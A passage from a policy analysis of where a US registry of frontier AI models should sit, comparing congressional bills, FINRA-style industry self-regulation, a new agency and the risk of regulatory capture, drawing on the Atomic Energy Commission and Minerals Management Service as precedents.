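Blumenthal and Hawley's framework for an AI law, published on September 8, 2023, called for an independent oversight body. Companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with the body and pursue a licence, according to *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. Applicants would have to test for harm before release and disclose what went wrong afterwards, and the body could audit them.

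Registration was therefore the first step in a licence application. The register would have held details of each model, as McKernon and colleagues wanted, but it would also have included many companies nowhere near the frontier, such as firms selling face-recognition software to the police. The senators set no threshold in computing operations and did not say who would lead the body.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. S. 2938, which he and Hawley introduced two years later, would give the work to DOE instead.

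Two other Senate bills of 2023 would have created regulators for the whole technology industry. Democrats Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont proposed a Digital Platform Commission. The President would choose its chair, and commissioners would serve five-year terms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate*. An 18-member council, with six members from digital platforms and others from universities and public interest groups, would draft codes and technical standards. The bill would have given the commission broad power over platforms but was not designed around a registry of individual AI models.

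Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced a bill to create a new commission on July 27, 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things* describes the 158-page bill, which would place an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms inside the commission. According to a summary from Graham's office, the bill would regulate companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon, and a platform could lose its licence for repeated violations.

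Licences depended on company size, so the commission would have worked closely with Google and perhaps not at all with a smaller company training an equally capable model. In 2023 that could have left out OpenAI and Anthropic. The four sponsors still cited AI when they joined forces. Bennet, Welch and colleagues wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, that "this moment requires a new federal agency". Neither bill became law.

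### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the most ambitious version, a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would have to approve advanced systems before release. Companies would also submit plans before development began, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Those plans would give the department a record of models that no one outside the companies developing them had seen, including models meant only for internal use. The department would be a cabinet-level agency advised by an expert board, so it would presumably have a secretary whom the President could dismiss at any time.

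The bill would pause advanced AI development until the department had rules in place, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the banned systems as those that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could overthrow the government. The first criterion would give developers a strong reason to test less and report less to a registry, because excellent results on a wide range of tests would be evidence that their product was illegal.

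### How FINRA gets its authority

The companies prefer a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses their staff and resolves disputes under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Members' fees pay for FINRA, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

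FINRA's power comes from federal law, which since 1938 has allowed brokers' associations to register with the SEC and regulate their members. Most firms that trade securities for the public must now belong to FINRA. Its rules generally need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can delete them or add to them. FINRA can fine or suspend a firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. A broker who resigned to escape FINRA's authority would have to give up the business.

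FINRA also keeps a register of firms and individual brokers, which it runs for itself, the SEC and state regulators, so one filing serves them all. The public can search part of it online to check a broker's employment and disciplinary history. McKernon and colleagues proposed a similar split between confidential and public records for AI.

An AI self-regulator does not have to answer to the SEC, which has extensive experience supervising such bodies but very little expertise in biological weapons. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points to bodies similar to FINRA for futures trading, power grid reliability and horse racing, each under a different agency. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) is therefore too narrow in describing the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to self-regulators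 in this way.

The supervisor must have power over the self-regulator, though. In November 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the horse racing arrangement because the FTC could not change the private body's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power the following month. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. An AI self-regulator would probably face the same limits, so it could not take the example developer's model off the market on its own.

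### What an AI version would register

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI on July 14, 2026. The industry would fund the body, independent technical experts would review models, and federal agencies and the national laboratories would help develop the tests. Companies would first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's report on his essay.

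In the voluntary stage, the body would know only about models that companies chose to show it, much like CAISI today. In the compulsory stage, its list of tested models would amount to a registry. The list would still omit models used only in-house, because testing would be required only for release.

Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who had proposed an AI version of FINRA that April, worked out a fuller design. Every entity with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join, whatever its revenue, and a government supervisor could add companies that deliberately stayed below the threshold. The membership list would be a register of developers. Models for internal use would also have to pass the safety tests, so the body would collect records on them too.

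Thomas would leave foreign open-weight models to the supervisor, because their developers have no reason to comply. The supervisor could test those models at public expense and keep a registry of the ones it cleared. A company could deploy a foreign open-weight model only if it was on that registry, and would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. This rule comes close to the ban on unregistered models that Hadfield and colleagues wanted, applied to the models that are hardest to recall.

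A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body. Thomas wants the charge to spread the cost and keep any one developer from having too much influence. It could also help find evaders if sellers had to break down their sales by customer, because the body could then look for large buyers that had never joined. The proposal does not include that requirement, and it would be worth adding.

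The agency would hold the secrets of competing companies. Thomas would let member companies lend engineers to the committees that draft the rules, but would keep the enforcement staff separate. The registry would have to stay with the enforcement staff, because otherwise an engineer on loan from one company could learn another's architecture or security gaps.

Congress would still have to choose a government agency if it relied on a self-regulator. Thomas considers an energy department, a trade commission and the SEC, finds problems with each, and chooses Commerce. The supervisor would grow out of CAISI's model-testing and coordination staff and be separate from NIST, where CAISI's standards work would stay. Commerce would decide who has to file, and the private body would hold most of the files.

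### What has happened to the idea

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering one of its own. According to the story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the new regulator would report to the SEC. The proposal followed complaints from AI companies about the June export directive against Anthropic and about changes officials had sought to OpenAI's Sol model before its release. It was still unclear how the regulator would test models or pay its staff.

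Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's plan. However, The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compared the plans from the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that all three wanted outside testing and a single standards body but disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

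Officials drafted an executive order to create the self-regulator and circulated it inside the administration, where it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning a body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing before release, incident reports and outside auditors, but the plan does not yet include enforcement powers.

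Without a law requiring companies to join, this version lacks most of what makes FINRA effective, because a company that refuses can go on selling its models. The founders could put pressure on outsiders by getting customers to expect certification, but a register that covers Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would mostly list companies officials already know.

At the end of September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary Joint Commitment with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. The commitment does not create a registry. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation.

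The versions would treat the example developer very differently.

| Proposal | Would it have to register? | Likely result of 100 days of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Yes, if its model is as advanced as GPT-4 | It would be working without a licence, but the framework sets no amount for a fine |
| Warren–Graham commission | No, because it runs no dominant platform | None |
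| Sanders–Casar department | Yes, before development | During the pause, possible closure of the company and up to 20 years in prison for individuals |
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | No | None |
| Thomas's body | Yes, as a compulsory member | Extra tests or monitoring, with large fines left to the supervisor |

### The case for starting fresh

Each existing agency has other work that could conflict with running the registry. DOE depends on AI companies for its Genesis Mission, NIST needs their goodwill to write standards, and the FTC might read a filing with an antitrust case in mind. A new agency would have one mission, and Thomas concedes that it "offers the cleanest slate".

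A new agency could also have its own pay scale. Thomas puts the cost of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. An office of 40 such people would cost $40 million, four times CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026. Split among 15 developers, that is about $2.7 million each, or 0.13 percent of what the example developer spent on AI. The industry could easily fund this, but in Thomas's judgement Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million. Congress has allowed some financial regulators to pay well above the ordinary federal scale, so a new agency could pay more than Commerce, though still much less than a private body.

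A new agency would give companies a single point of contact. Between June and October 2026, leading developers dealt with the Commerce Department over export controls, the NSA over the voluntary framework, the FTC over its subpoenas, and the White House over incident reports and the release of new models. One registry office could take a filing once and pass it to whichever offices needed it. But unless Congress also required those offices to use its records, developers would simply have one more office to deal with.

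Independence used to be another reason to create a commission. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House. He would rather have a private board write the standards and auditors check compliance, as in accounting. The government's only power would be a veto over who sits on the board. This model works well for accounting, but companies follow accounting rules because securities law requires audited accounts. A private AI standard would need a similar law to compel filings from developers that don't volunteer them.

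Thomas relies on the self-regulator's board for the independence that agencies have lost, because the President cannot dismiss the directors of a private non-profit. But in 2010 the Supreme Court treated the members of a nominally private board that oversees auditors as federal officers, partly because the SEC appoints them. If Congress or a department chose the directors of an AI body, a court might treat them as federal officers too.

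Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, a small commission that only kept the registry might still have members whom the president could not remove at will. Existing agencies could not easily take that form because they all have other executive duties. This is the best argument for a new agency, but it depends on how courts read a few sentences of the ruling. Another agency would also have to punish companies that did not file.

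A new agency would still depend on existing ones. It could absorb CAISI's testers, but it could not easily move DOE's weapons scientists or their classified computers, and by law it would have to pay the full cost of borrowing them. If Congress left CAISI in place, the two offices would compete for the same engineers.

### Political resistance

The White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on March 20, 2026, for Congress to turn into law. It asked for a single federal standard in place of competing state rules, as the legal blog Subject to Inquiry explains. It also recommended that Congress not create any new federal rulemaking body for AI and instead rely on existing regulators with expertise in their own fields and on industry-led standards.

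The position rules out a licensing commission and a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A private self-regulator fits better, since industry would write its rules and an existing agency such as the SEC would put them into effect. That may explain how the Treasury could promote one four months later, but the idea did not win enough support inside the administration. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the administration as torn, after it had resisted anything that looked like "an FDA for AI".

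Trump hardened his position in September, when he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart President. He still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball. But John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, wants an office with the power to block a model's release, Gadinis writes. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Sanders and Casar bill "faces long odds" in a Republican Congress. Some safety advocates found the bill too drastic. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but did not endorse the ban.

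Democrats will have more influence in the next Congress, but Trump could still veto a bill. A new agency is harder to get through Congress than a new office, because it needs its own leadership, budget and buildings, and the committees that oversee existing departments would lose some of their jurisdiction.

### How long a new regulator takes

Thomas expects a new agency to take years to set up. For comparison, Warren first proposed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2007, and President Obama signed the law creating it on July 21, 2010. It opened on July 21, 2011, with duties and staff from several existing agencies. It had about 970 employees in September 2012 and more than 1,300 a year later.

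The lack of a director delayed the bureau more than staffing did. Senate Republicans would not confirm one, so when the bureau opened, it could examine large banks, a duty it had inherited, but it could not begin supervising payday lenders and other companies that no federal agency had examined before. Obama appointed Richard Cordray while the Senate was on a break in January 2012, and the Senate confirmed him in July 2013, three years after the law passed.

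An AI registry would need far fewer people than the CFPB, perhaps 40 at first, and could take over CAISI's staff on the first day, so hiring should go faster. But its small size would not shorten a fight over the first director. On the CFPB's timetable, a registry agency whose law passed in July 2027 would open in July 2028 and have a confirmed head in July 2030, under a different President. The law could reduce the harm from this delay by letting career staff accept filings while the top job was vacant.

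The CFPB also shows how far a later administration can go to weaken an agency that Congress designed to be independent. The Federal Reserve funds it, so it does not need an annual appropriation. In February 2025 its acting director told employees to stop nearly all work, and in April the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 staff. A lawsuit delayed the dismissals. Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half that summer.

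### Creating one by executive action

The President could set up a registry body by order, without waiting for Congress. Thomas suggests a version of this for the self-regulator. The President could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims while they wrote testing guidelines. CAISI would approve the guidelines, and federal agencies would buy only from companies that followed them. This could start quickly, but it would not bind developers that don't sell to the government.

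The Cyber Safety Review Board is the closest precedent. President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create it on May 12, 2021, so that government and industry experts could investigate major cyberattacks much as safety boards investigate plane crashes. The department launched it in February 2022, after almost nine months, only about three months less than the CFPB took to open. The board had 15 members and no power to issue subpoenas. It published three reports, including a harsh one in 2024 on Microsoft's security failures.

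In January 2025, within a day or so of Trump's inauguration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of its advisory committees, including those of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board, which was just under three years old, never finished its investigation of how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.

A registry that depended on an executive order could end the same way. Its files would be more dangerous to leave behind than an unfinished report, because they could describe the security weaknesses and hazardous abilities of every leading model. An order can say where the files should go if the registry closes, but a new President can rewrite that instruction too. Only Congress can make the duty to protect the files outlast the registry.

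## The risk of regulatory capture under each choice

A statute can protect the registry's files from the next President, but it can't ensure that the officials who read them serve the public. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest because of industry influence. By this definition, an agency that fails because its budget is too small has not been captured, and neither has one that takes good advice from a company. A meeting with a lobbyist is not enough to prove capture either. The definition is hard to apply, though, because people disagree about what the public interest requires.

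In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established companies want regulation because it keeps out competitors. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which companies press for weak or unenforced rules. This second danger is more serious for a registry, because a yearly form does little to keep out a rival that can afford a frontier training run.

### How an agency comes to serve its industry

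Regulatory capture often starts when officials who don't understand an industry ask the people in it for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The agency running the registry would ask developers whether its form made sense, and they would suggest questions that are easy to answer. After a few years, the agency's staff might think about danger only in the form's categories.

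The agency that keeps the registry also needs staff who can understand the filings, and most people with that skill have worked for a developer or might want to. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. If there are ten, an agency engineer who antagonizes two of them has lost a fifth of the field's best-paying employers. That prospect can affect the engineer's judgment even if nobody makes a threat.

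An agency can also come to depend on fees from the companies it oversees. Until 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw savings banks and was funded by their fees, and a bank that disliked it could switch to another regulator. Washington Mutual supplied up to 15 percent of the office's revenue. The bank collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office. AI developers could not switch to a different federal registry, so their fees would give them less influence. But a registry funded entirely by a few firms would still lose revenue if one of them shrank or moved abroad.

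The strongest pressure toward regulatory capture comes from Congress, when it tells an agency to both promote and police an industry. Officials in such an agency can favor companies without feeling any conflict of interest, because delaying a company looks like failing at half of their job.

### Capture by political leaders

A President or cabinet secretary can also misuse an agency, possibly at companies' expense. Officials could pursue a critic of the administration over a late filing and overlook the same lapse by an ally. They could read a developer's list of security weaknesses just before negotiating a contract with that developer. This falls outside Wei and colleagues' definition of regulatory capture because industry does not cause it, but the registry would be no more useful to the public than one captured by industry.

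Fixed terms and independent funding protect an agency from presidential control, but they also make it harder for voters to correct an agency that has grown too close to its industry. *Trump v. Slaughter* has increased presidential control, and an informal request from the White House did the same at CAISI.

The two kinds of capture can also work together. By late September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups before the midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A donor with friends in the White House or on a congressional committee doesn't need to win over the registry's staff. However, the total doesn't show that the donations changed any particular decision.

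### What researchers have found about AI companies

The interview study by Wei and colleagues is the most detailed look at how these companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024, its lead author held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. The team gave each person a table of ways to influence policy, asked which ones mattered in AI, and coded the transcripts.

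Agenda-setting, or steering what officials think the problem is, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Interviewees described companies telling officials that regulation would make the US lose an "AI arms race" with China, and promoting their own safety policies as the model for any future law. Most feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors.

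Most of the 17 participants did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against that conclusion. The sample was small and not random, and no participant then worked for a company that builds general-purpose models, so the study records what well-placed observers believed. No rules for general-purpose AI were in force yet, so there was little to say about enforcement.

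At the time of the interviews, no interviewee thought companies were trying to shape the structure of regulation, such as which body would regulate them. But by autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body. They now have a position on who should oversee them, though they may have sincere reasons for preferring that design.

More recently, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which searched news coverage of major international AI events for signs of corporate influence. They looked for 27 patterns of capture and found 249 instances, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The most common were attempts to shape the debate and to get around existing law, such as antitrust, privacy and copyright rules. The researchers want policymakers to treat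 the problem as an emergency. Counting attempts in the news does not show that policy changed as a result, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a report from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). At their third-quarter rate, the first three companies would spend $30 million a year, three times what Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026. Some of that money goes to lobbying on chips, data centers and government contracts rather than safety rules, and POGO notes that some of the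 companies favor more oversight.

Groups other than AI companies could also capture the agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would face pressure from doctors, lawyers, schools and media companies whose work AI threatens. This is a good objection to a licensing agency with power over every use of AI, but those groups would gain very little from influencing a confidential registry concerned with catastrophic risk.

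### The Atomic Energy Commission

One of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed compared AI with nuclear power in the 1950s, when hardly any experts were independent of the industry. In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the nuclear weapons program, to encourage a commercial industry and to protect the public from it. One agency could not do both well, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history of the period.

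The conflict became public in 1956. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much more complex design than the reactors engineers knew best, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. In June, while the application was still pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency only if the committee kept it secret. On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one to grant a conditional permit.

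Strauss wanted to prove that private industry was building reactors, which is enough to explain his conduct without any bribe. The AEC also had few companies to choose from. A year earlier, only five companies or groups had announced plans for nuclear plants, about as many as the lower estimate of American frontier AI developers today. Refusing even one would have visibly set back a program meant to show that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. In 1966 a blockage in the Michigan reactor's cooling system melted part of its core without harming the public.

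The commission's structure did help Congress learn what the experts had found, because Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted no, told it. A registry under a single official would have no dissenting member to do that. In 1957 Congress made the expert panel permanent and required it to publish its reports on reactor applications. None of the bills for an AI registry includes a similar safeguard.

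In 1974, Congress separated the Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. By then, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted different agencies to do them, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. The 1974 law gave safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and nearly everything else to an energy research agency, which became part of DOE in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). DOE therefore descends from the half of the Atomic Energy Commission that kept the promotional work. Under S. 2938, it would again regulate an industry it relies on and wants to succeed.

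### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 because the government was doing a poor job of collecting oil royalties, according to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*. The agency leased tracts of seabed to oil companies, collected the money they owed, and policed safety on their rigs. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. Interior broke up the agency of roughly 1,600 staff about a month later, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*.

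A presidential commission found that the agency had had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" since its creation, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Every new lease brought in revenue, and every safety delay postponed some of it. *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, in the construction trade magazine ENR, quotes the commission's co-chairman, former senator Bob Graham, as saying that revenue had consistently taken priority over safety.

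Staff also got too close to the companies. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that nearly a third of the employees in the office that collected royalties in oil and gas instead of cash had accepted gifts from the industry.

The agency was weak as well as conflicted. Its funding stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. In KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011), Graham said that regulators were "consistently outmatched" because Interior lacked the expertise to enforce its rules. An agency in that position has to take the company's word even if all its staff are honest. Without money for experts, the FRONTIER Act's office would start in the same position.

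Nobody can show that a separate safety agency would have prevented the spill. According to Rusch's summary in *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, the companies working on the well. Carrigan also ties the breakup to public and political attitudes at the time, so it is better evidence of what officials believed than of what caused the accident. The commission's findings on incentives and expertise are the stronger part of the case.

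The commission also criticized the American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' trade association, for writing safety standards while acting as the industry's chief lobbyist, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. A private standards body for AI would have the same problem if its member companies used it to lobby.

### How the candidates compare

| Keeper | How companies could gain a hold | How political leaders could |
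|---|---|---|
| BIS | Its export decisions matter to AI companies and their chip suppliers | They can use export controls to punish a developer |
| NIST and CAISI | Developers can withdraw voluntary access to their models | They can change CAISI's director, duties and reporting line without a new law |
| DOE | Developers supply AI tools and computing credits | The Secretary answers to the White House for the Genesis Mission |
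| FTC | Its lawyers can leave for firms that defend AI companies | The President can dismiss commissioners at will |
| New Commerce office | A handful of firms pay its fees, and it has no money for experts | The Secretary appoints its head without a Senate vote |
| New agency | Nearly all its work concerns a few firms | The President can dismiss its head, unless it only gathers information |

Three of the six candidates belong to the Commerce Department, whose founding law requires it to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce. In July 2025 President Trump also ordered the department to set up a program to promote American AI exports. A registry in Commerce would have a conflict closer to the AEC's than its supporters admit, even if the registry staff did no promotional work. After the oil spill, Interior put safety and leasing into separate divisions. According to ENR, Graham and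 his co-chairman said this did not go far enough because the divisions still reported to the same senior official. Giving the registry its own Under Secretary would leave the same problem, since all of Commerce reports to one Secretary.

BIS has no duty to promote AI, and it is used to refusing companies what they want. But in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. Under that deal the government earns more when it approves more sales, an incentive much like the one at MMS. Few frontier developers sell chips, so this would affect the registry less than it affects export control, but the same leaders would run both.

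Developers can put pressure on CAISI without lobbying, because they can stop sharing their models if they dislike a finding. This may already affect what CAISI publishes, though the White House could equally be responsible for its silence about particular models. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and that is a problem for an agency that needs public trust. Mandatory filing would make CAISI less dependent on developers' goodwill for the registry, but it would still need that goodwill for testing unless Congress also required developers to provide access to their models.

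The FTC is the least exposed to capture by AI companies, because they make up a small share of its work and it has no duty to help them. It is more vulnerable to political pressure, as its draft policy on ideological bias in AI suggests.

A new agency would start with no other dealings with AI developers, but overseeing so few companies could make it vulnerable to capture over time. If it oversaw ten developers, its staff would come to know their counterparts at every company, and losing a single lawsuit could damage its relations with a tenth of the industry. An agency that also oversaw cloud companies and other large buyers of computing power would deal with a wider range of companies, including some with no reason to protect the developers.

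### Whether a register is harder to capture than a licensing system

Supporters of registration can argue that a registry is less prone to capture than a licensing office because it makes few decisions that companies would want to influence. A licensing office decides whether a company may earn money from a product, while a registry records details such as the company's address.

Guha and colleagues support the first half of this argument. They say AI regulation has an "alignment problem" of its own because a rule may not reduce the harm it targets, or may do so at the expense of another goal, such as competition. They call licensing "particularly susceptible to capture" and cite research that links lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will require licences for health care jobs. They describe registration as closer to checking a box.

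But a registry still requires decisions, and most of them are obscure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a threshold in computing operations leaves open what counts as training. A developer may use a large model to generate artificial data for training a new one, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and someone has to decide whether to count the computing used.

Suppose the example developer used 1.1 x 10^26 operations, including 1.5 x 10^25 to generate artificial data. If the agency holding the registry decides not to count those operations, the total falls to 9.5 x 10^25, which is below the threshold, and the company's 100 days without reporting would be lawful. Few people outside the industry would notice such a ruling, let alone object to it.

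The agency holding the registry would also decide when an updated model counts as new, which deletions to accept and which late filers to pursue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a captured Under Secretary could legally remove companies from the registry by raising the thresholds.

Companies could most easily capture a registry by persuading the agency that runs it not to enforce the rules. American law requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results in a federal database. Guha and colleagues describe a study in which almost 55 percent of sampled trials broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone despite possible fines of thousands of dollars a day. This does not prove capture, since the agencies may have had other priorities. The effect on the public is much the same either way, and missing records attract less attention than dangerous drugs do.

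Registration seems safer than licensing if the agency can only register models. A company that captured a licensing office could keep its rivals out of the market, which it could not do by capturing a registry. This advantage shrinks if the agency can also suspend a registration, as Hadfield proposes, or advise on an emergency order to stop a model, because companies and politicians would then have much more to gain from controlling it.

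### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is publication. The FRONTIER Act would already make the list of registered companies public. The agency holding the registry could also publish its rulings on what counts as training, every extension it grants, and the number of late filings and fines. This would let outsiders spot favoritism in the rules without revealing any model's weaknesses, but they could not check whether officials had ignored an alarming confidential report. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would do much to curb industry influence. A panel of outside experts with security clearances, required to tell Congress when the agency overrules it, could review some of what the public cannot see.

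Congress can limit the effect of fees by fixing them in law, so that the agency running the registry cannot offer a lower fee in exchange for anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees, but Congress decides how much it may spend. The same arrangement would suit a registry, though companies could still lobby Congress over its budget. An office with no appropriation would be worse, because it would be tempted to let companies pay for its staff. One interviewee described government posts that stay empty unless an outside party pays for them, and said companies can fill the gap.

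Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to get right. Congress could bar registry staff from owning shares in AI companies and from joining a developer for two years after they leave. If a federal job paid $200,000 a year and an AI company would pay Thomas's figure of $1 million, the two-year ban could cost an engineer up to $1.6 million in lost pay, and many good candidates would refuse the job. A ban covering only companies whose filings the engineer had handled would cost less, but in a field of ten developers it might still cover most of them. Wei and colleagues add that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to recognize a conflict.

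Enforcement by state attorneys general helps protect the registry from capture by either industry or the White House. Most states elect their attorney general, and the President can't dismiss them. If an Under Secretary friendly to industry ignored a missing filing, a participating state could still sue under the FRONTIER Act. But a state can only sue over violations it knows about, and the bill would give states incident reports, not evidence of unregistered training runs. Attorneys general also have political ambitions and donors, and some might sue mainly to embarrass a company or the administration. A right to see the registry's enforcement records would help those who take enforcement seriously, but more offices would then have access to sensitive files.

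The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could review the registry every year. Only Congress can remove GAO's head before the 15-year term ends, so a President has little influence over the findings. GAO could sample the confidential filings, compare them with reports on large computing clusters, and check whether officials treated similar companies alike. It could not order the agency holding the registry to change anything. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that GAO's head may not carry out the laws, because Congress can remove that official. Audits can also come too late. GAO put the Interior Department's management of federal oil and gas on its list of high-risk programs in February 2011, ten months after the Deepwater Horizon exploded.
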